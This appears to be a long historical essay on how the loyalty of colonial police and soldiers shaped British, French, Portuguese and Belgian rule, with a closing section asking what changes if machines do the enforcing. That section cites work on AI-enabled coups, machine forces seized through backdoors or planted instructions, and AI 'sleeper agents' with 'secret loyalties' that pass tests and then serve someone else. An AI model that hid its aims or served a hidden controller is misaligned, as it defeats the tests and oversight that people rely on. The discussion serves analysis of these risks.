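About four-fifths of Cypriots were Greek and most of the rest were Turkish. In April 1955 a Greek Cypriot organisation, EOKA, began an armed campaign for union with Greece. It treated Greek policemen who worked against it as traitors. That August an EOKA gunman shot Constable Herodotos Poullis in daylight on Nicosia's main shopping street. Other Greek policemen passed secrets to EOKA, so the British had reason to doubt even those who stayed in the force.

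According to the Cyprus Mail, many Greek Cypriots left the police, out of sympathy or because of threats, and the British replaced them largely with Turkish Cypriots. The mobile reserve, which dealt with riots, had 583 officers and men in February 1957. According to Hansard (1957), 560 were Turkish Cypriots and none was a Greek Cypriot, although anyone could volunteer. In May 1957 the full-time auxiliary police had 1,335 Turkish Cypriots and 46 Greek Cypriots.

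Some Greeks remained in the regular police. The same answer in Hansard lists 209 Greek Cypriots and 185 Turkish Cypriots of the rank of sergeant or above. Greeks were still a narrow majority at those ranks, but their share was far smaller than in the population. The split between the two communities was widest in the units that faced crowds. Similarly, Arabs in Palestine had kept doing routine work after the government stopped trusting them against the rebels.

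Hansard's *Police Mobile Reserve and Auxiliaries* records that in June 1958 an MP asked what the government was doing to rely less on its police reserves in Cyprus. The Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, replied that EOKA terrorism was "entirely responsible" for the lack of Greeks. He was probably right that a Greek who volunteered would have been risking his life, but his answer did not explain how a reserve with no Greeks could keep order among a mostly Greek population.

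Britain also sent troops, perhaps 30,000 at the peak. In 1954 a minister implied that Cyprus could never expect full independence, but in February 1959 Britain, Greece and Turkey agreed to it. Here again, the police had broken down several years before the decision. In the meantime, British planners had concluded that they needed only bases on Cyprus, not the whole island, and the agreement gave them two. This probably made it much easier to leave. EOKA's campaign, including its hold over Greek policemen, had made staying expensive, but Greece and Turkey also had to accept a settlement, and they did not do so for lack of reliable police.

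### The Aden mutiny of June 1967

Aden, a port at the southern tip of Arabia, was different because Britain decided to leave before local forces broke. Aden belonged to the Federation of South Arabia, a group of mostly small states whose rulers had counted on British protection. In February 1966 a British defence review announced that Britain would give up its Aden base by 1968 and would not defend the federation after independence. The federation's soldiers and policemen now had to work out who would pay them once the British left.

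The National Liberation Front, one of two rival nationalist movements in Aden, had won supporters in the army and police. It had also been killing the Arab officers of Special Branch, the political police, and the British had lost much of their information. In June 1967 the federal authorities suspended several Arab colonels who had objected to the choice of a new commander. Soldiers rioted in their barracks on the morning of 20 June. Police in a neighbouring camp apparently thought the British were attacking. They opened fire and killed eight British soldiers in a passing lorry.

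Rumours that British troops were shooting Arabs soon reached the armed police in Crater, a crowded district inside an extinct volcano. The police fired on British patrols, and nationalist gunmen joined in. Twelve more British soldiers died there. The death toll usually given for the day is 22, higher than on any other day of fighting in Aden. The mutineers probably numbered only a few hundred.

The British recovered the barracks that day but pulled out of Crater and sealed it off for nearly two weeks. Their commanders were reluctant to use heavy weapons, partly because a massacre of Arab police might have turned the rest of the South Arabian Army against them. British officers and civilians were scattered among its inland garrisons. Auchinleck had much the same worry about the INA sentences, although in Aden the men had already killed British soldiers.

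On the night of 3 July the Argyll and Sutherland Highlanders went back into Crater under Lieutenant Colonel Colin Mitchell and met little resistance. The armed police returned to duty under his supervision, and the authorities did not put them on trial. Britain needed them for its last few months of rule, and a treason trial would have conflicted with preparing the force for independence.

Britain had decided to leave Aden 16 months before the mutiny, so the mutiny did not cause that decision. The announcement of the withdrawal helped break the local forces. The mutiny may have affected the timing a little. In June the government had set independence for January 1968, but the last British troops left on 29 November 1967. By then the Federation had fallen apart and the South Arabian Army had declared for the National Liberation Front.

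### Why did the police feel the pressure first?

Like the constables in India, these policemen lived among the people they were supposed to arrest. Rebels could threaten a policeman's father or persuade the shopkeeper not to serve his children, so they did not need to defeat him. This probably explains why the trouble among the Arab police in Palestine eased when the government dealt with their food and their families, even though their politics had presumably not changed.

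The Trans-Jordan Frontier Force stayed loyal and active during the revolt, although many of its 700 Arab soldiers came from Palestine and three-fifths of the force served there. The General Staff thought this was because the men saw themselves as the army of neighbouring Trans-Jordan and as above Palestinian politics. They also lived as soldiers, which must have made it harder for rebels to reach them individually. But barracks alone were not enough, since the RIC had lived in them for generations, in small stations in the middle of the villages it policed.

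As in India, policemen had to think about the next government. Killingray and Anderson call the handover of the police one of the most sensitive parts of any transfer of power. In Ireland the new rulers disliked the old police so much that the RIC disbanded in 1922. Its men received generous pensions, but Gannon notes that the Irish Free State generally paid those of the long-serving Irish constables, who could therefore end up drawing pensions from the rebels they had fought.

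Some refusals were less open than the one at Listowel. In February 1948 a crowd of ex-servicemen and their supporters marched on the governor's castle at Accra, in the Gold Coast. Killingray and Anderson write that the European officer in charge, Superintendent Imray, warned that his men would fire. The official inquiry found that the constables appeared not to have heard his order to fire. Imray took a rifle from one of them and fired six shots himself. The constables may really not have heard him over the noise, but this would also have been a good excuse for a policeman who wanted to avoid shooting his neighbours.

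This is one reason headcounts can mislead. An Arab constable who caught burglars but ignored rebels still counted as a member of the Palestine police. Alon, summarising Anderson and Killingray, adds that colonial governments tended to call in the army when they doubted their policemen, and damaged their own legitimacy by doing so. The remaining local police then had to work for an even less popular government.

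### What did the replacements cost?

Outsiders were expensive. In the summer of 1920 the RIC more than doubled a new constable's pay, from 31 to 70 shillings a week, or about £80 to £180 a year. An Auxiliary got £1 a day before allowances, about £365 a year. If everyone's pay rose as fast as a recruit's and the force grew by half, the wage bill would have been about three and a half times its level at the start of 1920. This is a rough estimate, because pay at other ranks may have risen more slowly.

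In Palestine the government shared the expense with some of the Jewish communities, which paid their own supernumerary police. This gave those communities armed men whose wages did not depend entirely on Britain. The British could rely on Jewish recruits to fight the Arab revolt, but the recruits' longer-term loyalties were not to Britain. Alon cites research showing that Jewish policemen collected intelligence for the Haganah, the main Jewish underground army. About 700 former members of the Palestine police later formed the nucleus of Israel's police force.

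A local policeman's knowledge was also hard to replace. John Tangney, who resigned from the RIC in 1920, said his job since 1918 had been to lead soldiers around and point out the men they wanted. The typical British recruit, an unmarried man in his twenties from in or near London, could not have done that. His war service did not necessarily help either. General Macready, the army commander in Ireland, warned that a fine soldier who had served only in France would be useless against ambushes until he learned a new kind of fighting.

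According to the staff history in the Qatar Digital Library, police stations in the Arab villages of Palestine supplied practically no information about rebel bands, although they were very well placed to gather it and some had wireless sets. The British removed some of the sets, and during at least one operation they sent British policemen to a station just to keep the Arab constables off the telephone. At other times British policemen went out after armed bands while soldiers took over their beats, and neither group did the other's job very well.

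In Ireland the replacements did the most damage through reprisals. On 20 September 1920, after gunmen killed a police officer in Balbriggan, north of Dublin, a mob of Black and Tans attacked the town. They killed two men, destroyed a hosiery factory, burned four pubs and damaged or destroyed 49 houses. Such attacks turned moderate opinion in Ireland and Britain against the government, according to 1914-1918-online's *Black and Tans and Auxiliaries*.

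Leeson shows that most of the Black and Tans were ordinary ex-soldiers, not convicts released from prison as is popularly believed, and that the RIC was already taking reprisals before they arrived. He thinks British constables tended to follow the example of the Irish ones they served with, good or bad. Gannon adds that people often blamed the Black and Tans for killings by the Auxiliaries or by Irish police. So both outsiders and local men could be brutal. Both were frightened, shunned by the public and angry about dead comrades, and the government did little to restrain them. But when men from Britain burned Irish towns, they helped republicans, who had long said that the police were a foreign army.

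Recruiting from a minority avoided some of these problems but created a worse one, because attacks on the police could set off violence between communities. In the autumn of 1920 the government raised a special constabulary for the north of Ireland from Protestant loyalists, who had their own reasons to fight the IRA. In Cyprus, the Turkish auxiliaries opposed union with Greece and readily resisted EOKA. But Greek Cypriots shunned them, so they learned little about EOKA. When EOKA killed a Turkish policeman, Turkish Cypriots could see it as an attack on their community, and crowds sometimes took revenge on Greek shops and homes.

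The British had put men from one Cypriot community in uniform and sent them to search the homes of the other, and the police were still divided in this way when Cyprus became independent in 1960. Fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots at the end of 1963, and by the following spring a United Nations force was trying to keep them apart. The British had not started the quarrel between the two communities, and Turkey would have taken an interest in the island whoever policed it.

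## Why did empires also end where local soldiers stayed loyal?

Several imperial powers gave up colonies where local soldiers had stayed loyal, which suggests that unreliable soldiers were not the main reason empires ended. Britain gave up Kenya seven years after African soldiers and auxiliaries helped it defeat a rebellion there. France conceded independence to Algeria although many more Algerians had carried arms for the French than against them. African soldiers were still fighting for Portugal in 1974, when Portuguese officers overthrew the government in Lisbon. Without local loyalty, though, these rulers might have left sooner.

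### Did the constables at Accra hold their fire?

Up to 2,000 people reached the crossroads on the way to the governor's castle during the ex-servicemen's march in Accra in February 1948. They stoned the police, the wind spoiled the tear gas, and some of the marchers called on the African constables to abandon their duty. Superintendent Imray fired on the marching ex-servicemen himself. Some accounts say the African police refused to fire, but he had very few men who could have fired. The police had 3 officers, 3 inspectors and 90 other ranks on duty around the town, and only the ten under Imray's own command had rifles.

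The commission of inquiry thought that Imray's men did not hear his order, perhaps because he was standing in front of them. People in Ghana, formerly the Gold Coast, often tell the story differently. Graphic Online, a Ghanaian news site, says that Imray's second-in-command, Inspector Issa Kanjarga, thought the order unlawful and countermanded it in Hausa. MyJoyOnline, another Ghanaian site, reports both versions without choosing between them.

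The Kanjarga story closely resembles that of Chander Sing at Peshawar. An inspector who cancelled his superior's order in front of a hostile crowd would normally have faced a charge, and the commission examined the shooting so closely that it would probably have noticed him. But the commission also had a reason to prefer an explanation that did not cast doubt on the police force. The constables did hold their fire, but it is unknown whether they meant to.

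Even the number of dead is disputed. Hansard (1948) records the government telling the Commons on 1 March that one rioter had died. The commission later counted two dead at the crossroads, one of them an ex-serviceman, while Ghana commemorates three veterans.

Riots spread to other towns, and 29 people died in all, according to *Riots on Gold Coast*, a newspaper summary of the commission's report. The governor asked for more troops, identified in Hansard (1948) as battalions of the Nigeria Regiment. So Britain could still use African soldiers from one colony to keep order in another.

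The riots in the Gold Coast alarmed British officials, partly because there had been so few police. The commission recommended political reform as well as better policing, and Britain largely agreed. Kwame Nkrumah won the 1951 election from prison, and the Gold Coast became independent in 1957. Britain went on transferring power even after it had enlarged the police, so a shortage of dependable constables cannot have been its only reason for doing so.

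### Kenya's Home Guard

Kenya had a much larger war. Mau Mau was a rebellion for land and self-government among the Kikuyu and the neighbouring Embu and Meru peoples of the central highlands. Britain declared an emergency in October 1952 and fought the rebels with British battalions, the police and the King's African Rifles (KAR), a regiment it recruited across East Africa. It also organised Kikuyu, Embu and Meru villagers into a Home Guard, often called the Kikuyu Guard. The National Army Museum says the Guard eventually had 25,000 members.

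*The Enemy Within* (Branch 2007) cites official figures of 11,500 rebels killed, along with 1,800 African loyalists, 170 African members of the regular forces, 63 European combatants and 32 settlers. On the government's side, about 21 Africans died for every European. The official total is probably too low. The historian David Anderson thinks about 20,000 people died, and Caroline Elkins has suggested a far higher number.

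In its first year the Home Guard was unreliable. Some of its men avoided fighting the Mau Mau or gave them somewhere to sleep, and a few helped free rebel prisoners from a lorry. One official admitted that it was "very hard to say who is a loyal Kikuyu". Perhaps nine-tenths of the local population had taken the Mau Mau oath, many under threat, so many Home Guards must have taken it too.

The guard became more dependable as the government began to win. In April 1954 the security forces surrounded Nairobi, where the rebels got many of their supplies, and detained 24,100 people over the following month. Branch dates the spread of loyalism to the second half of that year. This looks like bandwagoning, but here it helped the government.

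These forces also reduced support for Britain. In June 1953 KAR soldiers killed about 20 Home Guards near Chuka, in Meru. Because the soldiers came from elsewhere, they were less open to local pressure, but they were also less able to tell who was on their side, or cared less about it. The Home Guards murdered and robbed people in the villages they controlled, and sexual abuse was widespread. They became so undisciplined that the government replaced them with a better-supervised Tribal Police at the beginning of 1955.

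Britain had won the war against Mau Mau in Kenya's forests by the end of 1956. Yet it accepted at a London conference in early 1960 that Africans would have a majority in the colony's legislature, and Kenya became independent in December 1963.

### Hola and Nyasaland, March 1959

On 3 March 1959, African guards under European officers beat 11 prisoners to death at Hola, a detention camp in Kenya. The guards were carrying out a plan, approved by officials, to force the prisoners to work. The government at first blamed contaminated drinking water. When the truth came out, MPs on both sides of the Commons attacked the government. The guards' obedience damaged British rule much more than a refusal would have.

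On the same day, the governor of Nyasaland declared an emergency and arrested the nationalist leader Hastings Banda, with many of his followers. Officials had worried about the police. The force was small for the population, and its constables had relatives and neighbours who supported Banda's party. The governor brought in troops from the Rhodesias, some of them white reservists. The police mostly obeyed, and soldiers and policemen killed about 50 Africans during the emergency.

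In July 1959, an official inquiry under the judge Patrick Devlin concluded that Nyasaland was, no doubt only temporarily, a police state. The governor had sent for reinforcements because he was worried about the police, but the actions of the combined forces embarrassed ministers in London. Banda was out of prison by April 1960, and Nyasaland became independent in 1964.

Iain Macleod, who became Colonial Secretary in October 1959, later agreed that he had deliberately speeded up independence, and said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed in Africa. He was worried about how much force Britain would have to use if it stayed, so even perfectly obedient African soldiers and police would not have reassured him.

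### Algerians in the French army

From 1954 to 1962, France fought Algeria's National Liberation Front, or FLN (not the Aden movement of the same name). At the peak it had about 400,000 troops in Algeria, most of them from France. In about 1960, roughly 200,000 Algerian Muslims were serving on the French side. Some 60,000 were regular soldiers or conscripts, and a similar number were harkis, auxiliaries on short contracts who usually fought in their own districts. The rest were other auxiliaries and armed village guards.

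The FLN had perhaps 20,000 regular fighters inside Algeria at its strongest, in 1958, and far fewer by 1961. Those figures understate its strength, because they leave out its part-time fighters, couriers and fund-raisers, and the army it had waiting in Tunisia and Morocco. Still, in most of Algeria a Muslim under arms was more likely to be serving the French than the FLN.

Historians generally describe desertion as low for the size of the force, though some defections were serious. In 1956 the French secretly armed a group of Berber villagers in Kabylia to fight the FLN, then discovered that many of them had been working for the FLN from the start. They left with several hundred weapons. In October 1957 men of a camel company in the Sahara killed their French superiors and joined the rebels. But even if one in 20 of the 200,000 had joined the FLN and the rest had obeyed, r − d would have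 been 0.90, and France would still have had the equivalent of 180,000 extra men.

Desertion counts leave out shirking, so the true figure for usable force would have been somewhat lower. Some harkis paid dues to the FLN or passed it cartridges while drawing French pay, partly as insurance. But the army still broke up most of the FLN's larger units in 1959 and 1960.

President Charles de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, in the middle of this successful offensive and while the number of harkis was rising fast. The war was expensive and isolated France abroad, and he doubted that France could ever absorb Algeria's Muslims as equal citizens. When he visited in December 1960, huge Muslim crowds came out with FLN flags in Algiers and other towns. Recruiting tens of thousands of men in the countryside had not made French rule popular. In January 1961, about three-quarters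 of those who voted in a referendum backed his policy.

Disobedience in the French army came mainly from Frenchmen. In April 1961 four retired generals seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. He broadcast an order forbidding anyone to obey them. Many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. De Gaulle might have lost power if the conscripts had obeyed the officers who backed the coup.

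### The officers who overthrew the government in Lisbon

Portugal fought three African wars at once, in Angola from 1961, Guinea from 1963 and Mozambique from 1964. It had only about nine million people and a dwindling supply of willing conscripts, so it relied more and more on soldiers recruited in the colonies. According to official figures, local recruits made up less than a fifth of its troops in the three territories in 1961 and about two-fifths in 1973, when the total was nearly 150,000. In Mozambique the share was over half. Some of these recruits were white settlers, but most were African, and the figures leave out large African militias.

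On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement overthrew Portugal's dictatorship. Its members were mostly captains and majors who had served several tours in Africa. They had first organised over promotion. The government was short of officers, and in 1973 it allowed men who had entered as conscripts to become regular officers after a short course, sometimes overtaking graduates of the military academy. The movement soon demanded a political end to the wars as well. Indian sepoys and ratings had also moved from complaints about their service to politics, but the Portuguese officers were in a position to capture the capital.

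African troops had no part in the coup. All three territories were independent within 19 months. In the formula for usable force, M failed in Portugal, while most of L held.

African recruits may have contributed to the coup indirectly. Without them, Portugal would probably have had to negotiate earlier, before its career officers had spent more than a decade returning to wars that many of them thought they could not win.

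### Why did the men stay?

Few of these soldiers and auxiliaries seem to have fought because they wanted Europeans to rule them indefinitely. In *The African Rank-and-File* (1999), the historian Timothy Parsons asks why East Africans served a power that denied them full citizenship. He argues that the KAR lasted because the colonial state, the British army and the askaris each got something from it. Their interests often conflicted, so the KAR needed constant bargaining over how the askaris should live and what status they should have. This is close to Robinson's theory of collaboration, applied to ordinary soldiers.

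Soldiers could make the same sort of bargain with a new employer. African troops in German East Africa, later Tanganyika, fought hard for Germany in the First World War, and some followed their commander until he surrendered in November 1918. But as the Germans retreated far from the troops' home districts and victory became unlikely, more of the troops deserted or changed sides. From April 1917 the British formed two new battalions, the 6th King's African Rifles, largely from Germany's former African soldiers in prison camps. The unit then became the garrison of Tanganyika under British rule.

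Some veterans of a later generation claimed to have secretly supported Mau Mau while in uniform, but after independence they had good reason to remember themselves as rebels. In *Mau Mau's army of clerks*, Parsons doubts the common belief that ex-soldiers were central to the rebellion. Few Mau Mau generals had combat experience, and those who had served in the colonial forces had mostly been in labour or support units, like the Indian soldiers who mutinied in 1946.

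Money does not explain the first Kenyan loyalists very well. Service in the Home Guard was unpaid at first. Even after the government improved the benefits in December 1953, a full-time guard got the equivalent of 15 shillings a month, half the 30 shillings that a man in a labour gang in the same district was supposed to earn. Mau Mau supporters taunted the guards for working for nothing.

Branch finds many other motives. Kariuki Kiruma joined after Mau Mau killed his brother. Devout Christians refused the oath and needed protection from people who might kill them for it. Neighbours carried old quarrels into the war. In Kangema, up to 30 per cent of the guards were conscripts, and once they had served, they were too closely associated with the government to leave safely. Elsewhere, chiefs enlisted known Mau Mau supporters to keep an eye on them.

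Land became the most important reward. Many Kikuyu believed that a man earned the right to speak in public by working his own land and supporting a household, an ideal Branch calls "self-mastery". Mau Mau had promised land to people who had none. In June 1954 a captured fighter told the police that many who had taken the oath now thought loyalism was a better way to get what Mau Mau wanted, because the government would reward loyalists with land after the war.

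Loyalists benefited from the peace. The government restricted coffee licences to people who had not taken the oath, paid school fees for loyalists' children and put loyalists in charge of much of the land redistribution. Governor Baring told the Home Guards of one district, "You have earned the right to lead your people". But many poor loyalists got little land and left to look for work on European farms or in Nairobi.

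Branch relies partly on letters that loyalists wrote to government newspapers. People writing these letters during an emergency had an incentive to please officials, and the government used the letters as propaganda. But some writers said openly that they still wanted self-government and expected Britain to grant it when the country was ready. They had sided with the government in the war without agreeing to permanent British rule.

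Algerians who served the French had similar reasons. The French army moved about two million villagers into guarded settlements, away from their fields, and a harki's wage could feed a family there. The FLN's violence deterred some people from working for the French, but other men enlisted after the FLN killed their relatives. In May 1957 it massacred about 300 men near Melouza, an area sympathetic to a rival nationalist movement, and some survivors turned to the French for protection.

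### The Congo, July 1960

Some of the colonial armies with the best records of obedience mutinied soon after independence. Belgium had ruled the Congo through the Force Publique, which in 1960 had about 25,000 African soldiers, roughly 1,000 Belgian officers and no African officers. The Belgians stayed in command after the country became independent on 30 June.

On 5 July the commander, General Émile Janssens, assembled soldiers in the capital, Leopoldville, and wrote on a blackboard that nothing would change after independence. He meant to restore discipline, but the men had just seen clerks become ministers. Soldiers in Leopoldville and at Thysville, a garrison town to the south-west, mutinied that day. The prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, promoted every soldier by one rank, dismissed Janssens and began replacing the Belgian officers with Congolese.

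These concessions came too late to stop the mutiny. Soldiers beat and raped Europeans, and most of the Belgian officials fled. On 10 July Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent, and the next day the mining province of Katanga declared independence. The United Nations sent a force that eventually reached nearly 20,000 men. Grievances over rank and command had helped break up the state within two weeks, but Katanga also seceded because its leaders had been seeking autonomy and had Belgian support.

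### East Africa, January 1964

When asked in mid-1960 whether the same thing could happen in Tanganyika, Julius Nyerere, soon to be its first prime minister, replied that there was "not the slightest chance" of a mutiny (Mazrui and Rothchild, 1967, *The Soldier and the State in East Africa*). His confidence was understandable: Time's *East Africa*, a news report on the mutinies that followed, recalled that officers could count on the askaris of the King's African Rifles to attack as ordered, whether the enemy was Somali or Japanese.

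Tanganyika became independent in December 1961 and renamed its battalions of the King's African Rifles the Tanganyika Rifles. On 20 January 1964 the First Battalion mutinied near the capital, Dar es Salaam. The soldiers wanted higher pay and African officers to replace the British ones. The Second Battalion mutinied the next day at Tabora, hundreds of miles inland. On the 23rd, two companies in Uganda manhandled the interior minister over privates' pay. On the 24th, a battalion mutinied at Lanet in Kenya, which had been independent for six weeks.

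All three governments asked Britain for help. Britain sent 450 troops from Nairobi to Uganda, and British artillerymen dealt with the mutiny at Lanet. On the 25th, British forces landed near Dar es Salaam and disarmed the mutineers, reportedly killing three Africans. Nigerian troops later took over from the British. The former colonial power had rescued African governments from soldiers it had trained, whose complaints included their British officers.

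Hansard (1964) records 47 British officers and NCOs on loan to Tanganyika's army. The Spectator (1964) reported that senior British officers and the defence ministry were already working on a plan to replace all of them with Africans by the end of the year. Telling the soldiers about this plan might have removed their demand to replace the British, but it would not have met their demand for higher pay.

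*The 1964 Army Mutiny* (Bjerk 2021) describes the mutiny in Tanganyika as initially little more than a labour strike. Bjerk thinks Nyerere accepted British intervention after his government found evidence of a plot to kill leading politicians and seize power. Parsons also wrote that radical trade unionists and dissident politicians made contact with the soldiers, but Bjerk notes that Parsons had little further evidence and largely left the plot aside. Both accounts are compatible with a mutiny that began over pay, since such a mutiny leaves a government without its army for a few days and other people may try to take advantage.

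Timing mattered too. On 12 January revolutionaries overthrew the government of the nearby island of Zanzibar. On the 17th Tanganyika sent police there to help restore order, so it had fewer armed men at home when its army mutinied. The men at Lanet knew about the mutinies in Tanganyika and Uganda. In Granovetter's terms, a battalion with a threshold of one or two could now mutiny. But soldiers in all three countries also had similar grievances, and might have mutinied separately.

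Mazrui and Rothchild explain the mutinies as a problem of new states, whose soldiers no longer had the loyalties of tribal warriors and had not yet acquired a national patriotism. Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's prime minister, rebuked the mutineers on 26 January by saying that askaris had served the British loyally, so an African government could expect even greater loyalty. Mazrui and Rothchild point out that loyalty to the British must sometimes have meant opposing Kenya's nationalists.

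A lack of patriotism seems an incomplete explanation for the 1964 mutinies. The British airmen who struck in 1946 came from a long-established nation, and they too complained about conditions of service. The governments of 1964 differed from the colonial ones mainly in what they could offer and threaten. Britain had been able to bring in its own battalions against a mutiny, and it had a long record of paying its soldiers. The new governments had no comparable reserve until they asked for British help. They had also told everyone that Africans would now run the country, which made it much harder to justify keeping British officers.

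Most askaris are probably best understood as loyal to an employer, and ready to bargain with the next one. They gave more trouble after independence than before it, which is hard to explain if they were secret nationalists. They also demanded that British officers leave, which men devoted to Britain would hardly have done. Loyalty to an employer explains how the same army could obey a colonial governor for decades and then mutiny within a few years against a government of its own people. Some officers and soldiers, though, surely felt a deeper attachment to their regiment.

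### What could loyal forces buy?

Loyal local forces mainly gave empires more time. In Kenya they helped Britain win the war and gave it several years to arrange the succession. Britain eventually transferred power to politicians who had not fought in the forests, and Branch shows that many loyalists kept their land and influence after 1963. Britain might have had to deal with a very different group in 1954 if the Home Guard had collapsed. The Algerian auxiliaries likewise helped the French army gain a military advantage, but France used little of it to protect them.

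Hiring local men could save a ruler money, but their loyalty could not persuade voters at home that a colony was worth keeping or guarantee that metropolitan officers would obey. Their obedience could even make colonial rule harder to defend in Parliament, as it did at Hola and in Nyasaland.

Loyal local soldiers also created an obligation for the colonial power that lasted until the end of its rule. The agreement that ended the Algerian war in March 1962 promised that nobody would suffer for having supported the French. The French army disarmed the harkis, its Algerian auxiliaries, and sent most of them home. In May, Louis Joxe, the minister for Algerian affairs, ordered officers not to bring harkis to France outside the official scheme and threatened to punish any who did. FLN fighters and other Algerians then killed large numbers of harkis, mostly after independence in July.

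Estimates of the number of harkis killed range from about 10,000 to 150,000, and many historians doubt the highest figures. Tens of thousands of harkis and their relatives reached France, where many spent years in camps. President Emmanuel Macron asked the harkis for forgiveness in September 2021, 59 years after the French army disarmed them. In Guinea-Bissau, the new government executed African commandos who had fought for Portugal.

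## What would change if machines did the enforcing?

A ruler with automated enforcement would use machines for surveillance, policing and armed force, with few or no human hands between the order and the act. Such a ruler would seem to escape the pressure that colonial governments felt from their soldiers and police. The argument has five steps:

1. A ruler who faces serious opposition needs force, or at least a believable threat of it.
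2. In the colonies, most of this force came from local men, who could withhold it or turn it against the ruler.
3. Rulers who doubted these men avoided some orders and made some concessions, even when nobody had mutinied. Through these men, the population had some hold on a government it could not vote out.
4. Machines would have none of the reasons that led men to refuse orders or change sides.
5. A ruler with enough machines could therefore stop making those concessions.

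The colonial record supports the argument's claims about human soldiers fairly well, although doubts about their loyalty usually affected when and how a colonial power left more than whether it left. The claim about machines is a prediction, and the conclusion also assumes that the ruler would not come to depend on someone else instead.

Three works from 2025 apply versions of this argument to modern states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which human soldiers and police limit what a government can do to its people. A government that badly harms its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup, or an uprising that they do nothing to stop. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both checks.

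In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even dictators need a coalition of supporters, but could do without one if drones and robots followed their orders "with total loyalty". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, is more concerned with how a small group might seize power in the first place, including in an established democracy.

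None of these writers had an automated army to study, though some partly autonomous weapons exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a United Nations panel's report of drones that tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya, apparently without direct human control, and a Ukrainian commander's claim that his side already ran fully robotic operations. But attacking an enemy army is a different job from controlling a population, which involves years of searching houses, guarding prisoners and questioning witnesses.

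### Family, pay, comrades and weapons

Rebels in Ireland and Palestine put pressure on policemen through their families and the shops they used. This kind of pressure would not work on machines. Colonial governments tried to get the same protection by bringing in outsiders, but the outsiders knew too little about the people they were policing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance more pervasive and more accurate, so a ruler might get good information from enforcers with no local ties. This seems plausible for information about movements and phone calls, but it is less clear that cameras could replace what villagers used to tell a constable they trusted.

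Most colonial soldiers and policemen served for pay, and most of the mutinies arose from grievances over pay, promotion and conditions. Machines need power, spare parts and software, but they have no such grievances. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, so nobody knows what a robot policeman would cost.

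A machine also has no career to protect. This may matter more than wages, because local forces tended to weaken once their members expected the ruler to leave. In Aden, the announcement of a British withdrawal helped break the local forces. A machine would work as well in a government's last week as in its first. But the company that serviced it could delay spare parts if it was unsure who would pay next year's bill, much as cautious policemen arrived late at riots.

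Soldiers talked to one another and watched what their comrades did, so a few refusals could set off many more, as in Granovetter's model. Machines can exchange signals, but they would have no reason to join a refusal because others had, unless their designers built them to or made a mistake. But copies of one program would probably respond to the same situation in the same way, so a fault in one machine could be a fault in all of them. After 1857 the British kept their regiments different from one another so that a mutiny in one would not spread to the next. An army of identical copies would not have that protection.

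Colonial soldiers could also defect and take their weapons with them. A machine has no motive to defect, but somebody else can take control of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways: political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyber-attack. They point out that a cyber-attack is especially attractive to an enemy because it can transfer the owner's forces to the attacker. Defection also gave rebels their enemy's forces, but the Arab policemen whom the British feared losing in 1936 would have joined people who shared their grievances. A captured drone could end up with a foreign government or a disgruntled engineer, and neither need care about the population.

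### The usable-force formula with machines

The formula for usable force needs only small changes when machines replace the local troops:

Usable force = M + (w − h)A

M is still the number of metropolitan troops. A is the size of the machine force, measured by the number of soldiers it replaces. A share w of the machines carries out the ruler's orders, and a share h is under someone else's control. The rest are broken, jammed or switched off.

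The table uses the earlier example, in which the ruler has 40,000 metropolitan troops and needs 150,000 men to keep control. Machines equal to 200,000 soldiers now replace the local forces.

| What happens | w | h | Usable force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breakdowns | 0.90 | 0 | 220,000 |
| Breakdowns, and an attacker captures 18 per cent | 0.72 | 0.18 | 148,000 |
| A shared fault stops every machine | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
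| An attacker captures every machine | 0 | 1 | −160,000 |

A negative number means the ruler's opponents have the stronger force. An attacker would need to capture fewer than one machine in five to leave the ruler slightly weaker than those opponents.

The same average reliability can carry different risks. If each machine has its own one-in-ten chance of failing on a given day, the failures even out across so many machines, and the ruler can count on very nearly 180,000 of the 200,000. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that a single fault stops them all, the average is the same, but one day in ten the ruler has only the 40,000 metropolitan troops. That risk might make a cautious ruler hesitate over a dangerous order, as the British did when they were unsure of their men.

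Testing should reduce the uncertainty. Auchinleck had no safe way to find out how the Indian Army would react to severe sentences for the INA officers, but a ruler could test an order on machines in simulation as often as he liked. Davidson and colleagues warn, however, about systems with "secret loyalties", which would pass the tests and then serve someone else in service. Researchers have built simple AI "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become much harder to detect.

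A ruler could probably also enlarge a machine force faster than a human one. The Indian Army doubled about every 21 months in the Second World War, but only by relaxing its recruiting standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a robot that costs $100,000, earns its owner $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in under six months, so if owners reinvested everything, the number of robots could double about that often. The figures are guesses about civilian robots, and shortages of factories and materials might well slow this growth. Even then, an army of copies could grow without becoming less experienced or less reliable.

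### A human ruler who commands the machines

A president or dictator with a machine army would still depend on the people who built it and could control it. They might number a few thousand or a few dozen, far fewer than the roughly 200,000 Indian soldiers the British relied on in 1939, and they would have less in common with the rest of the population than those soldiers did.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has similarly said that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, as quoted by Magee on The Health Care Blog. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main worry about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Critics such as the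 AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win regulation that would hurt its competitors, an accusation Amodei rejects. His company's interests are a reason to treat his forecasts with care, but his point about autocracies does not depend on those forecasts.

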